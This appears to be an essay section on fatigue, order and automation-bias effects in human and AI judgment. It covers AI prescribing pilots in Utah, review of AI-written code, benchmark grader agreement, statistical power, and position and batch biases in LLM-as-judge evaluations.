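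Awareness may not help much. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose suggestions had no added errors. The course evidently didn't stop the errors from influencing them, but it may have reduced the effect, which the trial couldn't test because it included no untrained physicians. The German grant programme's warning to interviewers about the contrast effect was similarly disappointing.

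Dratsch proposes other remedies in an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing users how probable each of the system's answers is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammogram experiment didn't test any of these.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, and it can't treat severe acne.

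The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory safety stops. Later, physicians check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, along with every reported harm or disagreement. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a third version, with daily reviews in the middle stage. The safety protocol attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is the version that binds the company.

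Nobody appears to have measured fatigue or order effects among these physicians, but different influences could matter at each stage. When a physician has to approve a prescription in advance, the AI's recommendation could anchor the decision, and a patient waiting for treatment adds some pressure to approve it. Bad prescriptions may also be rare, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that this makes them easier to miss. Moderate acne may look mild right after a much worse case, which matters because the system is supposed to refer severe cases to a person.

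Agreeing is even easier when the physician reviews a prescription after it has been issued. The patient may already have started using the cream, so a physician who objects has to contact the patient and change the treatment, while one who agrees has nothing more to do. Reviewing prescriptions weekly rather than daily also makes each batch longer, so the physician's standards can drift more between the first case and the last.

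The main problem with sampling is that reviewers see so few cases. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a month, 2 percent of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20. The sample has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one wrong prescription. If the physician notices only 70 percent of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 25 percent. When the physician finds no errors, it would be hard to tell whether the physician was inattentive or the system made few errors that month.

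Careless reviewers can also help a system meet the 95 percent threshold. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A careful physician rejects eight of the ten wrong prescriptions and two good ones, agreeing with the AI in 90 cases. A hurried physician rejects four wrong prescriptions and one good one, agreeing in 95. The system now meets the threshold although it is no better, and six patients get the wrong treatment instead of two.

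A second physician helps, but less than it might seem if both see the AI's recommendation first, because the same plausible mistake could mislead both. Agreement with the AI would be much more informative if each physician wrote down a treatment before seeing the recommendation.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla said that clinicians had agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. In a separate Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations to renew. The two figures don't show which system is better, because the tasks differ and agreement doesn't prove that either the clinicians or the AI were right. The 91 percent figure also came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state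 has begun an independent review.

Utah used to let Doctronic move to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 within each group of medications. This stops a long record with one common drug from counting as evidence about a rarer one. The state's medical board has also raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots. Outside auditors will examine Nolla's decision records, which will give the state some evidence besides the reviewing physicians' verdicts.

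### Twice as many changes to review

Software developers submit each proposed change to shared code as a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

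The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. These figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, so people did more reviewing but did not keep up with the growth in pull requests.

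A heavy workload might make reviewers less thorough, just as emergency physicians ordered different tests when they had many patients. But He and colleagues didn't measure how strained the reviewers were, and the company deliberately moved some of the work to automated reviewers and automatic approval. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

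Reviewers don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. After the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. The company's labelling wasn't random, so the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the comparison didn't account for.

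Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change declined slightly. This is only weak evidence that the thinner review did no harm, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it.

Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious bug. Reviewers catch six, and developers revert one of the four that get through. Then the reviewers become overloaded and catch only four, so six get through. If developers still revert one and patch the other five, the revert rate stays at 1 percent even though reviewers miss 50 percent more bugs.

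Something like this could have happened at the company, since AI makes patches quicker to write. According to estimates by He and colleagues, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge of new bugs.

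The revert rate also wouldn't reflect security holes that nobody has found yet or code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues therefore treat the steady rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out other harms. I would read it the same way on the narrower question of review, where the fall in written comments is more direct evidence than the steady revert rate.

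Public code projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that had no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that had such signs, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. The gap could therefore come from a few prolific contributors whose work gets little review, rather than from reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

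Reviewers now use AI too, so automation bias can enter their work. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Most also said they checked whether AI comments were valid, but checking those comments can't reveal bugs that the AI didn't flag.

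### Experts who grade close models

Benchmarks of professional work also depend on people to judge AI output. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for MKA's narrower verdicts. GDPval's lower agreement matters most when two models are nearly equal.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each grader finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

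agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 71 percent gives a *q* of about 82 percent. If one model's work is better in 55 percent of comparisons, such graders will prefer it in only about 53 percent. They would need about 950 comparisons to put the better model two standard errors above a tie, whereas perfect graders would need 400. At more than an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, the extra comparisons would take over 500 hours of expert time.

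Having three graders vote on each comparison would reduce the number of comparisons needed to about 570 but require about 1,700 verdicts. Under these assumptions, developers would do better to spend the graders' time on new tasks, if they have enough of them.

The calculation changes if graders disagree because they want different things. If one lawyer prefers a short memo and another a thorough one, the ranking of two closely matched models can depend on which lawyers the benchmark recruited, and collecting more comparisons from the same lawyers won't fix this.

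Scores are also harder to compare when different people grade different models, because some graders are stricter than others. Suppose graders' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, and five people grade each model. Two equally good models will then typically score about 5 points apart because of chance differences in who graded them, however many answers each person marks. If the same people grade both models, their general strictness cancels out.

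A high agreement rate can also result largely from easy items. Two graders who each pass a random 95 percent of answers will agree about 90 percent of the time without reading any of them. MKA's graders did far better than that, but a rate near 90 percent may mean little if almost every answer passes.

The approval rates from the Utah pilots measure how often physicians agree with the AI, not how often they agree with each other. The acne pilot could measure the second if its two physicians judge each prescription separately and the company publishes how often they differ. Readers could then tell whether 95 percent agreement with the AI is higher or lower than agreement between physicians.

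## Designs that can detect order and fatigue effects

Tiredness or the order of the items may be part of the reason two experts disagree about an AI system's work, but a developer needs a suitable test to find out. Research on judges, nurses and other experts gives some idea of which tests work. In the table, "none known" means that no analysis plan written before the study appears to be public.

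| Claimed influence | Was the order unrelated to merit? | Was the right answer known? | Was the analysis fixed in advance? | Reported effect | Standing after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late place in an Israeli parole session | Disputed | No | None known | Approvals fell from 65% to almost 0; from 60% to 30% in newer data | Decline reappeared, cause unclear |
| Heat, asylum rulings | Weather yes, but judges partly chose the dates | No | None known | 1.1 points fewer grants per 10°F | Failed after corrections and in more years |
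| Lost sleep, federal sentences | Yes, the date was fixed | No | None known | Sentences 5% longer | Not found in later years |
| Previous case, asylum judges | Mostly | No | None known | 0.5 to 3.3 points | Plausible, size uncertain |
| Previous case, loan officers on flat pay | Yes, randomised | Yes | None known | 8 points | Plausible, but few decisions |
| Previous call, baseball umpires | No, but the analysis controlled for pitch location | Yes | None known | 1.5 points | Plausible, not closely rechecked |
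| Previous candidate, interviews | Yes, as-if random | Estimated from two other ratings | Yes for grants, no for hiring | 6 points (grants), 13 (hiring) | Strongest evidence for an order effect |
| Long shift, Swedish nurses | Yes, as-if random | No | Yes | *d* of 0.05 or less | Large effect ruled out |
| Late place in a mammogram batch | Yes, random direction | Mostly, from biopsies and follow-up | Not for position | Recalls fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over 200 cases | Well supported, little change in detection |
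| Late place in a class list | Partly, through surnames | No | None known | 0.03 SD between the ends of the alphabet | Plausible, cause unclear |

The best-supported effects come from the interview and mammogram studies. In both, a timetable or a computer set the order, so cases could not end up first because they were strong. The researchers could also estimate the quality of a case without relying on the person they were studying. Both effects are much smaller than the original parole result.

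Baseball pitches don't come in random order, but precise tracking of each pitch makes this matter less. The asylum result has no such check, so it depends more on the cases coming in random order. The decline in favorable Israeli parole rulings is real, but it is poor evidence of fatigue because researchers still dispute how the cases were ordered.

The heat study had a good source of random variation, but that wasn't enough, and its result did not hold up when re-examined. Roodman had not preregistered any estimates for his own review, so to guard against the same problem he mostly applied the two sides' existing methods to new data instead of devising his own.

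### How many decisions a test needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will get a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. For a comparison of two equal groups of decisions, such as early and late ones, a useful rule is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of decisions needed in each group, *p* is the overall approval rate and δ is the shift to detect. The rule gives 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

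The 16 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of a significant result. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because estimates vary by chance, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, for 80 percent of them to be significant. The standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

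At an approval rate of 50 percent, a study needs about 400 decisions per group to detect a shift of 10 percentage points. Halving the shift quadruples the number of decisions needed, so a study needs about 3,700 per group to detect a shift of 3.3 points, the largest estimate for asylum judges, and about 17,800 to detect a shift of 1.5 points, the estimate for umpires.

Studying rare events takes even larger samples. Screening finds cancer in about 0.88 percent of women, so a 10 percent fall in detections would lower that rate by only 0.09 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 180,000 women per group. A developer testing whether tired reviewers miss rare failures in AI output has the same problem, and can't solve it by waiting for enough failures to turn up.

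### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can still produce a significant result by luck, but the estimate will then usually be too large. Suppose the true shift is 3.3 points and a study has 400 decisions per group. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so an estimate must be at least 6.9 points, more than twice the true shift, to be significant.

The study has about a 15 percent chance of finding a significant effect, and the average significant estimate will be about 9 points. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see an effect almost three times its real size. A second team that uses the 9-point estimate to plan its study will collect far too few decisions, probably find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the effect doesn't exist.

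The 23-point gap estimated for moderate loan officers is probably too high. It rests on roughly 280 decisions. If the true gap were 8 points, which is the estimate for all officers on flat pay, a study of this size would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, and its significant estimates would average about 15 points. Moderate officers may still have alternated more than the others.

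### An audit for a labelling pipeline

Suppose 50 raters each compare 200 pairs of AI responses a day for ten days, which gives 100,000 labels. If the developer compares the first quarter of each day with the last, each group has 25,000 labels. The smallest shift the developer could detect is about 1.3 percentage points if the labels are independent, and somewhat larger if labels from the same session resemble one another.

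The developer has to decide which shift to look for. A parole board can become harsher, but a choice between response A and response B has no harsh side. The outcome could be how often raters choose the longer response, the one on the left, or the one that experts consider correct. An audit could work as follows:

1. Randomise the order of the items separately for each rater, and randomise which response appears first.
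2. Record when each label started and ended, when the rater took breaks, and which items came before.
3. Show each rater about 5 percent of the items again, hours or days later. Swap the two responses in half of these repeats.
4. Add items with known answers at random positions.
5. Write down the outcomes, comparisons and rules for excluding data before anyone sees the labels.

Random order ensures that late items are no harder than early ones, on average, but not that the same raters are still working late in the day. If tired raters go home early, this selective dropout could hide the effect of fatigue. The developer can avoid this by fixing the length of the sessions or by assigning breaks at random. Random breaks would also show whether breaks help.

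The swapped repeats follow an idea from research on AI models that grade other models' answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often a model changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, then subtracted how often it changed it when given the same prompt again. The same subtraction works for people. If raters change their choice in 15 percent of plain repeats and 19 percent of swapped ones, position accounts for about 4 percentage points. With 2,500 repeats of each kind, the audit could detect a difference of about 3 points.

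Repeating comparisons with the two responses swapped would reveal position bias that may not show up in the overall share of left-hand choices. If half of the raters lean toward the response on the left and the other half lean toward the one on the right, that share will be 50 percent even though every rater is biased.

Repeating items can't reveal an error that a rater makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI models as graders. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias, with one position winning about 69 percent of the time instead of 50. A human rater who always prefers confident answers would look just as reliable. Items with known answers can expose such a habit if those answers are correct and the habit would lead the rater to choose wrongly on some of the items.

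These items shouldn't all be easy. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items still gave unstable ratings elsewhere. They also recommend including some requests that have the same meaning but different wording. In their own small survey, about 13 percent of participants scored such requests inconsistently. This test adds little work, but someone has to check that the requests mean the same thing.

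The analysis code needs a test too. In their interview study, Radbruch and Schiprowski repeatedly shuffled the order of the candidates in their data and reran their analysis to see what estimates it would produce when order could not matter. A developer can do the same with the labels from each session. If the code still finds a fatigue effect in shuffled data, the fault is in the code or the method. An analysis can pass this test and still contain other mistakes, such as using the wrong time zone.

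### Separating wavering from disagreement

Repeated items also show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from occasion noise. The calculation needs two averages:

occasion noise² = ½ × average squared difference between one rater's two answers to the same item

total noise² = ½ × average squared difference between two raters' answers to the same item

The factor of one half is needed because both answers vary, so their difference has twice the variance of a single answer. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves the lasting differences between raters.

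For a choice between two responses, we can code one response as 1 and the other as 0. The squared difference is then 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match, so each average is the share of pairs that differ. Suppose raters contradict themselves on 15 percent of repeated items, and two different raters contradict each other on 30 percent. Halving these shares gives an occasion noise squared of 0.075 and a total noise squared of 0.15, so half of the disagreement between raters comes from individual raters wavering and the rest from lasting differences between them.

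Clearer questions or better working conditions may reduce the wavering, but no amount of rest will change the lasting half.

The estimate of occasion noise will be too low if raters remember their first answer, or if both answers come from the same session, because a bad mood could affect both equally. Varying the delay between the first and second answers helps to check for these problems. If raters change 8 percent of their answers after an hour but 15 percent after three days, the one-hour estimate was probably too low.

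If all raters see the items in the same order, comparing their ratings won't reveal a shift that they all share. Giving each rater a separate random order makes the shift detectable, because some raters will see a given item early and others will see it late.

### What the remedies can fix

Breaks are popular, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Breaks of at least an hour seemed to help interviewers, but breaks didn't seem to help the Swedish nurses or the mammogram readers. A ten-minute break every two hours takes up about 8 percent of paid time, which may be worth it for the raters' sake. Someone who labels 200 pairs a day can't take an hour between items.

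Shorter sessions should help if raters get tired, but they could make contrast effects worse. In the grant workshops, the previous candidate had the most influence on the next judgment early in the session, and splitting one long session into several short ones creates more of these early positions. However, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the last applicant on one interview day had no detectable influence on the assessment of the first applicant the next day, so each new day starts with one unaffected judgment. A developer should find out which problem the raters have before changing the schedule.

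Having more raters judge each item reliably reduces independent errors, including occasion noise. Because extra raters are expensive, they are best used for close calls, where a single label is most likely to be wrong.

Written criteria take little effort to reuse, and narrow questions seem to produce more agreement than broad ones. But written criteria don't necessarily stop people from comparing one case with the last. The consulting company in the interview study trained its interviewers and had them score specific abilities in a highly standardised way, yet the previous applicant still had a large influence on their assessments. Neither this study nor the benchmarks of professional work compared the same raters with and without written criteria, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

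An independent second review can catch individual lapses if the reviewer doesn't see the first verdict and gets the items in a different order. Discussion is a weaker check. At the grant workshops, a committee could adjust the ratings of borderline candidates after discussing them, but this typically changed only two or three of about 150 votes, and the order effect remained in the final decisions. Reviewing everything twice doubles the work, so a developer might give a second review only to close calls and a random sample of the rest.

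Extra raters and second reviewers do not correct an error they all share, such as a preference for readable answers. Written criteria help only if they address that error. Breaks and shorter sessions can reduce a shared error caused by tiredness, but not a preference that raters hold even when rested. Randomising the order takes almost no effort, but it only spreads the effect of position more evenly across items.

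### Replacing raters with models

AI models can do much of this grading, and they don't get tired. A developer can also give a model each item in a fresh conversation, so that it has no memory of earlier items, which is impossible with a person. But the order of two answers can still affect a model's judgment, and so can other items in the same conversation.

In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the two answers hardly affected the newest general-purpose models. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond what repeating the comparison in the same order would produce. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21. Every model had instructions to ignore the order.

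The same study tested eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They are attractive because the typical general-purpose model from 2026 costs 37 times as much to run. All eight were sensitive to position, and the worst changed 24 of 100 verdicts beyond chance. Asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes this effect by design but doubles the cost.

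Other recent tests are less favourable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries in both orders. The models contradicted themselves in 24 to 53 percent of cases, where random choice would give 50 percent. These figures include changes that would have happened without a swap, and the models and the task were different. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate models were usually less sensitive to position, but one of the stronger ones still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts.

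The way researchers read a model's verdict can also inflate the order effect. To save money, some look only at which answer the model is most likely to name in its first word or symbol, without letting it write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs where the model would not naturally have started with a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed 90 percent of the verdicts with this shortcut, but 47 percent when the model wrote its reply. In most of the paper's tests, the shortcut changed accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

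Grading many items in one prompt also saves money, but it brings back the influence of neighbouring cases. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then judge the same items in different batches. For harmful comments and short exam answers, changing the batches changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions for five small models and 6 to 15 percent for four larger ones. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed fewer decisions. The effect of changing batches was much weaker for star ratings of reviews, where the right answer was usually clear.

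The models' overall accuracy barely changed because some decisions got better while others got worse. An audit that looks only at averages can miss such changes. Two sets of grades can each be 75 percent accurate and still differ on up to half of the items if their errors are on different items.

Some of the changes went in one direction. One model flagged 49 percent of comments as harmful when given them one at a time, but only 31 percent in batches. Even when Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from 15 different batches, it differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8 to 18 percent of cases. They recommend giving ambiguous items to the model one at a time. Storing the shared instructions, instead of processing them again for each item, removes most of the extra cost.

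Earlier answers in a conversation can also affect a model's later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a series of questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers before the test question. This history changed the models' answers by about five percentage points on average, and 50 earlier questions had no more effect than five. That doesn't look like fatigue, which should build up. The direction of the change is unclear, because the text describes a shift toward the earlier answers, but the reported average is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from them. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the problem in either case.

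Order effects are therefore easier to remove from models than from people. Shared errors may be harder to remove, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. Different models can also share errors, since they often learn from similar data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that a panel of models can seem to provide more independent evidence than it does, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes added little accuracy because of shared errors.

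Lukassen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they rewrote answers in an emotional tone. The rewriting changed many verdicts, even among the newest models, and the cheap and expensive models tended to change their verdicts on the same items. It may have misled the models, or it may have made the answers less clear and therefore worse. The researchers point out that only human judgments of the same items could settle which.
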